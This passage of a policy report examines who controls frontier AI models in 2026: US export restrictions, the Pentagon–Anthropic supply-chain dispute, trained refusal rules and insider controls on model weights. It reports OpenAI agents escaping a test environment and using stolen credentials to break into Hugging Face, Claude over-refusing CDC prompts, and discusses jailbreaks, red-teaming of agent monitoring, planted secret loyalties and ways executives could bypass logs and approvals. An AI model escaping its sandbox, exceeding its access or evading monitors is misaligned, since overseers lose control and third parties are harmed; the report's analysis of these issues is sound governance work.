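Commerce withdrew its controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the withdrawal to a fresh evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks that a controlled item will end up with someone who should not have it. According to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. Fable became available worldwide again the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick had written on X that the two sides had worked to ensure the model had "alignment" with US interests. "Alignment" here could mean security fixes or something much broader.

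OpenAI's restrictions ended in a similar way. The administration gave its approval on 7 July, and GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government and the leading companies were negotiating access "case-by-case, in real time". According to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, during which OpenAI made many changes.

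On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the executive order had asked for, where government and industry work together to find and confirm software flaws and organise repairs. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the agencies in charge as the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. Gold Eagle collects knowledge of unrepaired flaws in one place but does not decide who may use a model. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering such data in federal systems could make those systems a target. The information would also be valuable to an insider who wanted to exploit the flaws before they were fixed.

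Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the framework for reviewing models was finished by the start of August, but that the White House would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. Representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House on 4 August to read it. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that the framework covered only closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps. Open-weight models were exempt for the time being. Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, were leading the process jointly.

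By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the framework published. Stan (2026) pointed out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Small developers therefore have to guess which abilities will trigger a review of their next model.

Companies hoping to become trusted partners have a similar problem. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that businesses were unsure how the programme worked, even though membership was perhaps "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Early access to a model that finds software flaws is worth money to a security company, and without published criteria, the best way to get it may be to cultivate officials.

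Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that six developers had signed a joint commitment with the White House on independent audits and "robust internal controls". The phrase "morally binding" suggests that the commitment has little or no legal force. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered, who had access to the text and whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments.

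### The security case and the charge of licensing without law

Officials had reasons to worry about these models. Anthropic itself had warned Washington about what Mythos could do. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained that the company had alarmed everyone but conceded that "there was some truth to it". Anthropic's announcement of 2 June also supports the officials' case. The company said that releasing Mythos-level abilities to the public would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built, but it released Fable within ten days.

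Anthropic answered that testers, including the US and British governments, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. The method officials had described was much narrower and amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the method found a few minor flaws that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models could do the same without a jailbreak.

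Alex Stamos, an outside expert and former security chief at Facebook, agreed. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. He said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" thought the action had a factual basis. Kessler told the House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from those assessments. On the public evidence, the critics have the stronger argument about this particular jailbreak, though the government may have classified evidence that would change that conclusion. Their argument doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have released Fable so soon.

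The administration says companies take part in the wider process voluntarily. Adam Conner disputes this in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He argues that the government now sets the standard, helps choose the early users and approves the release date, and that these steps together amount to a licensing system Congress never authorised. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House, made the same complaint about GPT-5.6: "No law. No process. No oversight."

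Kessler's testimony supports Conner on this point. When asked what would make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the order's pathway. Developers can still decline to take part, but they know that Commerce once withdrew a competitor's product in an evening. But Conner acknowledges that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

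Just Security's article on the executive order, published before the June directive, predicted a more comfortable relationship between the administration and the leading AI companies. It argues that the administration governs by controlling chokepoints, the places through which goods, money or information have to pass, because that control lets it reward allies and punish enemies. According to the article, the companies would cooperate gladly, since a circle of trusted partners would protect them from smaller rivals and lend them the authority of the state.

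Only part of this has happened since. The large companies did get to read rules that everyone else lacked. But Anthropic protested publicly, OpenAI complied while objecting to the process, and both were losing sales while their models were restricted. GPT-5.6 went from 20 customers to the general public in 13 days, so no indefinite inner circle formed around it.

### A gate with a second operator

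Anthropic built its access controls to keep hackers out, but by late June the Commerce Department was deciding who could get access. The department didn't need access to the weights, technical staff inside the company or changes to the software to do this. The answer to the first of the four questions, who holds the lever, changed from Anthropic to Anthropic acting on instructions that one cabinet secretary could revise at will.

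Structured access made this easy because everything ran through one company's servers. The same control that lets a provider suspend a thief's account within minutes let Anthropic suspend every account on the evening a letter arrived. Officials could not have withdrawn Fable in this way if Anthropic had published its weights.

The episode was still far from capture. Nobody seized power, and officials did not take exclusive use of either model. Access is now wider than it was in the spring because independent researchers can apply for Mythos 5.2. There is no evidence that officials chose partners for their politics, but outsiders had little means of checking because the GPT-5.6 customers were not named. Both companies complied, so the episode does not show what would happen if one refused.

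Anyone who fears capture by a company's leaders also has reason to welcome what happened, because they should want an outside authority able to stop those leaders, and in June the government showed that it could act within hours. But the power to withdraw a model from the public does not stop a company from using that model internally. And if heads of government are the more likely captors, as nonplus estimated, it matters a great deal that this authority answers to the president and acted without the consent of a court, Congress or even other departments. Conner gives the example of an administration that names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, leaves out its Democratic counterpart and tells nobody.

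### What Congress could change

Four House members sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter titled *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, what criteria would restore access and who in the administration would decide. They wanted answers by 26 June, the same day Lutnick sent Anthropic the approved list. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House with similar questions before the August meeting.

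Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of that power, and courts would have to be able to review it. Congress might also be able to override a restriction. Conner names two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at parts of this. Anthropic, despite being the target in June, also believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

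Some people doubt that more legislation would help. Kessler told the committee that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security. Just Security warns that making the current process mandatory would entrench the companies that helped design it. That second objection would be much weaker if the law made the criteria and the list of partners public, because a small company could then see why it had been left out and challenge the decision.

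Whether such a law restrained a president who wanted to misuse it would depend on the details. A congressional override would do little when the president's party controls Congress. An expiry date is a stronger check, because the restriction lapses unless officials persuade a judge to extend it. But a law about formal orders would still have missed half of what happened in June, because OpenAI received a request and so had no order to challenge in court. To cover that case, Congress would have to make the government publish any request to limit a model's release or choose its first users, perhaps after a short delay where security requires one.

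## Limits a developer places on government use

Months before the June directive cut off its customers, Anthropic tried to restrict how the government could use Claude. The dispute that followed is the clearest test so far of whether a supplier can hold a state to limits on its use of AI.

A developer can limit government use of its model in three ways. It can forbid certain uses in the contract, which works if the customer complies, or if the developer learns of a breach and is willing to sue or end the contract. It can enforce the terms with filters that it runs and updates, but this requires keeping some control over the system after delivery. Or it can train the model to refuse. That training remains in every copy of the weights unless someone retrains the model to remove it, but a customer can also ask the developer for a version that refuses less.

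### A model its maker cannot see

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work, through platforms run by Anthropic's partners. The most detailed public account of the arrangement is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August.

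Once Anthropic has handed over a Claude Gov model, it cannot read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic's ban on certain uses was therefore, in Lin's words, "a purely contractual limit". If an official used Claude Gov to build files on American protesters, Anthropic would probably learn of it only from a leak.

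A military has good reasons not to let an outside company monitor its classified work the way Anthropic monitors its commercial customers, so the most powerful customers are also the hardest to monitor.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI portal for staff. It told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic's terms for the department already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to drop all but two of its remaining limits, keeping those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

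Anthropic thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons without human control, given the harm a mistake could do. On surveillance, it also thought the law was out of date. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the department that AI "fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans". For example, a promise to use Claude lawfully would not prevent an agency from legally buying more personal data than its staff could ever read, which a model could then turn into a profile of every citizen.

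Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 9 January 2026 that every contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its red lines. Michael later described this suggestion, one of two incidents that made the talks harder, as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

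The other incident concerned the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in the operation. According to media reports in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns about the operation with the software company Palantir. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

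### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

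Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, saying the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, President Trump posted on Truth Social an order for every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Defense Department and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred any company that sold to the military from buying Claude, even for work unrelated to its military contracts. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no legal authority for such a ban and that it would challenge any designation in court.

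Agencies began complying the same day. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Treasury and State departments cut ties with Anthropic, and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

The government's entire written rationale, a four-page memo by Michael, came afterwards and is dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." The next day the department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

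### Two laws, two courts

The department had used two laws against Anthropic, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. So far it has won in California and lost in Washington.

In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law at issue, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, that the government had punished it for criticising official policy, and that the company should have had a chance to respond first. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier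 than any other "black box" model. Lin did not order the department to buy from Anthropic, because the department is free to choose its suppliers.

The case in Washington depended on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which defines risk more broadly. On 8 April the federal appeals court there, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation while it heard the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing the department's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 25 September they upheld the designation two to one.

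The majority held that the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department reasonably feared how Anthropic might design Claude (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using models that never change.

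The two courts' technical findings are compatible. Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered, but it decides how to train the next one. But every developer has this power, so the majority's definition, read literally, could cover any model whose maker trained it to refuse a government request, including a request to help with something illegal. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts such as sabotage and not "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and risking the label.

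Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

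### The contract OpenAI signed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) gives the main terms and lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scoring. The first two are close to the limits Anthropic had refused to drop. But OpenAI agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes", and its limits rely heavily on existing law.

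The weapons clause, for instance, forbids the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If none of these requires human control, the clause doesn't either. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. But the published text gives a date for one Pentagon directive and none for "Department policy", so a government lawyer could read that phrase to include later policies.

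On 2 March, OpenAI and the department tightened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. The ban covers only intentional surveillance, which leaves open whether it protects Americans whose data an agency collects while looking for someone else.

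OpenAI relies more on its technical arrangements than on this wording. It supplies the model only through the cloud, runs the safety filters itself, and keeps its engineers and researchers with security clearances involved.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's cloud deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | Two uses forbidden outright | All lawful purposes, with three red lines tied largely to existing law |
| Can the developer check how the department uses the model? | No | Yes, according to OpenAI |
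| Who controls the filters? | The monitor cannot block requests | OpenAI runs and updates them |
| What can the developer change after delivery? | Nothing, except by supplying a new model | Its filters |
| What can it do about a breach? | Sue or stop supplying, if it finds out | End the contract |

On paper, OpenAI therefore has more power to interfere with the department's work than Anthropic did. Michael had warned in his memo that a supplier could change its safeguards during a war, and that concern applies more to OpenAI's filters than to Claude Gov. Yet the department signed with OpenAI and banned Anthropic. This suggests that it cared most about who had the authority to set limits, and would accept a supplier's filters as long as the contract recognized that the authority was the department's.

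In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". Anthropic later published his apology for it. The filters might work, but outsiders cannot test them, and OpenAI could loosen them under pressure without changing the contract.

### Who should decide what is lawful

The department's argument is serious. Voters choose the president, Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, and nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A commander shouldn't have to check a software licence during a battle, and letting a few technology executives decide which operations can go ahead would itself be close to capture.

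Anthropic accepted much of this, saying that operational decisions belong to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. Any supplier can also decline to sell something, and the department could have bought elsewhere without trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers.

The stronger reply is that the executive's own lawyers decide first whether a use is lawful, and a court may never hear of a classified use. A president planning to misuse the military would call the plan lawful. If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might have refused to take part, as Forethought fears, the company supplying it is one of the few outsiders still able to refuse.

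That reply works much better for fixed, public limits than for case-by-case permission. When a company publishes a ban on mass surveillance, everyone knows in advance what it will not supply, and Congress can overrule the ban. But executives get a say in particular operations if officials have to phone the company for an exception, and they could use it to favour one side. The department was right to object to that. Writing the two limits into law would be even better than having the company publish them, because they would then not depend on the choices of a company or a secretary.

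### Rules trained into the model

Anthropic has also tried to build a limit of this kind into Claude itself. Its constitution, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants Claude to behave. It says Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, as a soldier or an official might, even if the request comes from Anthropic. One of its few absolute prohibitions is on helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. To judge legitimacy, Claude is supposed to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections can still hold those in power to account, and whether the plan depends on secrecy.

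OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says less about coups specifically, but it rules out using the company's models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic life.

It is much less clear whether these rules apply to the models governments use. Anthropic says its constitution covers its mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models do not fully fit it. In the ruling, Lin wrote only that Claude Gov has some of the commercial model's protections. OpenAI says it does not give the department models with "guardrails off" or without safety training, but this would still allow a model that refuses fewer requests than ChatGPT.

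The Intercept published a contract document in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). The document came from more than 400 pages on the military's deals with four AI companies (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). OpenAI said it was an early draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation within hours. Whichever account is right, the request shows how a trained rule could disappear without any hacking, if a customer asks for fewer refusals and the developer agrees.

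Government agencies can also have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because rules suited to the general public didn't suit public health officials. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The opposite failure, in which a model helps when it should refuse, would matter far more in a seizure of power and would be harder to notice.

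The evidence in the Anthropic case gives little reason to rely on trained rules in unfamiliar situations. Neither side disputed that models can depart from their makers' goals, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Amodei's own case against autonomous weapons supports the same conclusion, because if Claude cannot be trusted to handle lethal force reliably, it may not reliably recognise an illegal order either. People plotting a coup could also split the work into tasks that don't look like a coup on their own, with one copy of the model listing officers by loyalty, another planning transport and a third drafting a press release.

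Testing could help, and the department already tests each Claude model with prompts that imitate real work before approving it. But those tests are designed to meet the customer's needs, and an agency might report it as a defect if its model refused to plan the detention of judges. To find out whether a government model would resist an unlawful order, someone outside the chain of command, such as a congressional auditor, would have to run the tests and be able to publish the results.

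### When rivals will supply instead

The War Department soon found replacements for Anthropic, announcing agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". At the end of August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the staff portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work that had used Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

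Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often. Buying from several suppliers is sensible, but it weakens every supplier's limits, because an official whose request one model refuses can try another. It also does not amount to parallel access, because a single executive branch is using all the models.

After Anthropic's refusal, the government could still use AI for anything another supplier would allow. But the refusal caused the department months of work and made public a negotiation that would otherwise have stayed private. OpenAI published its terms the day after signing and tightened them two days later, probably in part because of the public row, though it said only that it wanted to make its principles clear. By its own estimate, Anthropic could have lost several billion dollars of 2026 revenue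 under the full set of measures. Other suppliers will have noticed that risk.

A company's refusal has more force when its rivals can't offer the same thing. In April, while the government was defending its claim that Anthropic endangered national security, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Mythos, and the NSA had reportedly begun using it. If Anthropic had made its two limits a condition of access to Mythos, the department could not have replaced the company so easily. But this leverage lasts only until a rival catches up, and it is strongest when one company is far ahead, which is also when that company's leaders are most dangerous.

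## Controls on a developer's own leaders and staff

A company far enough ahead in AI to set terms for a government has models that no outsider can match. Its own people could misuse them too, and most of the internal controls meant to prevent this come from security teams that were trying to stop theft.

### Who can reach what

The engineers who run the training and serving systems, and the administrators who can grant access to those systems, have the most direct access to the weights. The main users of versions without guardrails are the teams that test for dangerous abilities. Unreleased models can have more users, since researchers may use them for everyday work such as writing code. A chief executive may have no login for any of these, but can tell someone who has one to run a query, or have an administrator create an account.

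Staff can bypass the public interface and its filters. The usage policy doesn't bind them either, because it is a contract between the company and its customers, and the company's own use of the model can't breach it.

Much of the effort to protect model weights is meant to stop them from being taken outside the company, but an insider can misuse a model without stealing it. A leader who wants help planning a power grab can run the model on the company's own chips.

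### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Anthropic described Model 2 modestly in August, and Mills' anonymous sources made much stronger claims in November. The two accounts don't measure the gap on the same scale.

Results give a better idea of what unreleased models can do. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at Anthropic, an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematics problems, and on 5 December both companies announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unreleased models also broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face's servers and look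 for information they needed for a task. A model that can do this to finish a test could presumably do it for an insider who asked.

The value of early access depends on what its holder can do before others catch up. The first user of a model that finds software flaws can exploit them before anyone else knows they need repair. Unpublished methods are also valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a developer whose secret methods were eight months ahead of a rival's could match the rival's model using half the compute.

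The stakes would be much higher with the systems Forethought has in mind, which could do a month's or a year's thinking in a day. A small group with sole access for thirty days would get between two and a half and thirty years of work from every copy it ran.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for its own use of its models. That principle is right, but applying it requires controls that work on the people in charge.

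### How the internal controls work

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needs to open the weights would ask a colleague, give a business reason and receive temporary access. Anthropic compares this to a vault that takes two keys, and recommends it for every system that developers use to build, train, host or deploy frontier models.

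How well a two-person rule works depends largely on who the second person is. A junior employee who asks a senior colleague for approval will probably face serious questions, but a senior engineer may be asking a subordinate, or a friend who approves twenty requests a week without reading any of them closely. Software can help by picking the approver at random from another team. But a chief executive can change the rule, or promote someone compliant into the approver's job, unless the company has split the key among holders it doesn't control.

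An AI system may also replace the second approver. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces senior engineers with an AI system that follows any legal instruction, after managers successfully argue that further ethical limits would hurt productivity. If a system like that approves requests, the chief executive effectively controls both approvals.

**Separation of duties** divides work among teams so that a plotter needs accomplices in several of them. For example, the person who writes the training code can't approve the model's release, and the person who uses a guardrail-free model can't edit its logs. Anthropic cites the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the US law on company accounts passed after the Enron scandal, as a precedent for this kind of shared review. The act constrains chief executives somewhat because outside auditors check the controls and executives must personally vouch for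 the accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. A company's voluntary version has neither requirement.

**A logged interface** lets testers use a guardrail-free model through an internal tool, without access to its weights. The tool records who asked what and how the model answered. A reviewer could notice that someone assigned to test for biological risks had asked which generals might accept a bribe. An engineer who maintains the tool may be able to turn off the recording, and the episode with Anthropic's contractors showed that one wrong setting can keep it off for about a year. A chief executive could also ask for an account that the tool doesn't record.

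**Fingerprints**, or hashes, protect against tampering. A computer calculates a short string from the weights file, and changing even one number in the file produces a completely different string. With a standard 256-bit hash, finding a second file that gives the same string would take around 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make. The company records the string when testing ends. Each server recalculates it before loading the model, and doesn't load the model if the strings differ.

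Checking a model's fingerprint against an approved list stops someone from swapping in an altered copy after testers have approved the original. It doesn't reveal a secret loyalty that was already in the weights when the company took the fingerprint, or stop someone from running a second copy on servers that skip the check. The chief executive can also change the approved list. To guard against that, the company could give each fingerprint to an outside body, which is safe because the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights. Auditors who later examined the model in use would then know if someone had changed it. Anthropic's 2023 recommendations include a related idea, a chain of custody that links a deployed model back to its developer.

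In **code review**, a second engineer reads each change to the training code before it runs, which makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty. But someone could plant the loyalty through the training data instead, and a reviewer would then have to spot a few doctored examples among billions of ordinary ones. Forethought also wants AI systems that do research to refuse to help insert secret loyalties or get around security. That would matter more as AI takes over writing and reviewing code.

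**Not training a guardrail-free version** means employees have no such file to misuse. However, the developer can no longer directly test what the model would do without its refusals. The protection is also limited, because models usually learn to refuse late in training, so an earlier version without refusals may still be on the company's servers, though it would be clumsy at following instructions. Anyone who can retrain the finished model can also remove its refusals. Against a chief executive, this control mainly delays misuse and creates witnesses, since somebody has to run the training job and the chips it uses will show up in the records. A developer could compromise by building the version for a test and deleting it afterwards.

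| Control | Junior employee | Senior engineer | Chief executive who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No standing access | Holds | Slows them down and leaves a record | Fails, because they can order permanent access |
| Second-person approval | Holds | Holds if they can't choose the approver | Fails, because they can replace the approver |
| Separation of duties | Holds | Mostly holds, unless they recruit other teams | Fails if every team reports to them |
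| Logged interface | Deters misuse | Fails if they maintain the tool | Fails unless outsiders receive a complete log |
| Fingerprints | Holds | Holds unless they control the approved list | Helps only if outsiders keep a copy and can inspect the model |
| Code review | Catches crude changes | May miss subtle ones, especially in data | Fails if the reviewers go along |
| No guardrail-free version | Holds | Fails if they can retrain the weights | Causes delay |

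Forethought says that security around guardrail-free models "should be robust against senior executives". Going by the last column, no company can achieve this with internal rules alone; it also needs outsiders who share control, or employees willing to refuse an order.

### What developers have promised and outsiders have checked

Anthropic said in 2023 that it was putting two-person controls in place. In May 2025 it described more than 100 security measures, including two-person authorisation for access to model weights and limits on how quickly data can leave the systems that hold them. The limits on data transfer work because the weights are so large. Copying out one terabyte at one megabyte a second would take more than eleven days, which gives a security team time to notice.

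The measures were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic promised protection only against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from employees who had no access to the systems that process the weights. The policy did not cover employees who had access or could request it, the people best placed to misuse the model.

RAND's framework for protecting model weights has five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable adversary than the last. The third adds programmes for detecting insider threats, and RAND thinks an ordinary company could probably achieve it. The top two require measures such as isolated facilities and staff vetting to government standards, and some of these measures may be impossible without the government's help. A government that vets the staff gains influence over who works near the weights, which is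 a drawback if heads of government are the more likely captors.

The RAND report extends earlier work on weights to research know-how. Know-how is harder to protect because it also exists in conversations and people's memories, whereas a company can keep weights on a few secured servers. RAND's main remedy is to divide up the information so that fewer people know all of it. This is a sensible defence against spies, but it would also help a chief executive hide a project, because an engineer who sees only one piece of the work is less likely to recognise a plot.

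OpenAI said in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Encryption keeps out everyone without the key, so the protection depends on who has the key and who can order them to use it.

Outsiders have checked one part of these arrangements, the systems that monitor the companies' own AI agents. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in March that a three-week review at Anthropic had found several vulnerabilities, none of which severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring system OpenAI was using in July. OpenAI has since said that it patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim (Reuters, *AI safety group METR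 finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*, 2026).

The OpenAI reviewers could read internal code and documents, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. They were testing whether AI agents could escape monitoring, so their findings provide little evidence about what an executive could do. But one of their main questions was how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitors. This also matters for capture, because an executive could use agents without leaving a record wherever OpenAI doesn't monitor them.

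OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The three dismissed researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to go ahead with its own version. Besides testing models, these evaluators could, if the company agreed, approve access to versions without guardrails or read logs of what executives ask the models. The chief executive could still remove them unless a contract or law prevented it.

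### Who can overrule the chief executive

A chief executive answers to a board, so whoever chooses the board could keep the company's leaders from changing the technical controls. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before the company went public in November, describes the company's unusual arrangement for choosing its board.

Control of Anthropic depends mostly on two special shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and to have no financial stake in the company. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to the filing, public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

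If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the founders' share, its votes follow the split among public shareholders, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at Anthropic for 90 days. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in the company, but this won't reduce their control, because they would still have a say over the share if they gave away 98%.

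The trust can put people on the board who could dismiss the chief executive, but it can't run the company. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees have their own class of shares, with votes on a few matters.

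A group entitled to a majority of board seats can also lose that majority when a seat is vacant. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), in early October, before the listing, the trust was entitled to four of the seven board seats but had filled only three. That left three trust-appointed directors and three others. Amodei, as chief executive, had the power to break ties. The trust's agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't check how someone might dissolve or change it.

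How well these arrangements protect against capture depends on who attempts it. An investor would find it very difficult to buy control of Claude. A founder acting alone would also struggle, since the other founders could outvote them and the trust's directors could remove them from management. The protection is much weaker if the founders act together. The main check would then be the trust, which would rely on directors who learn about the company largely from its managers.

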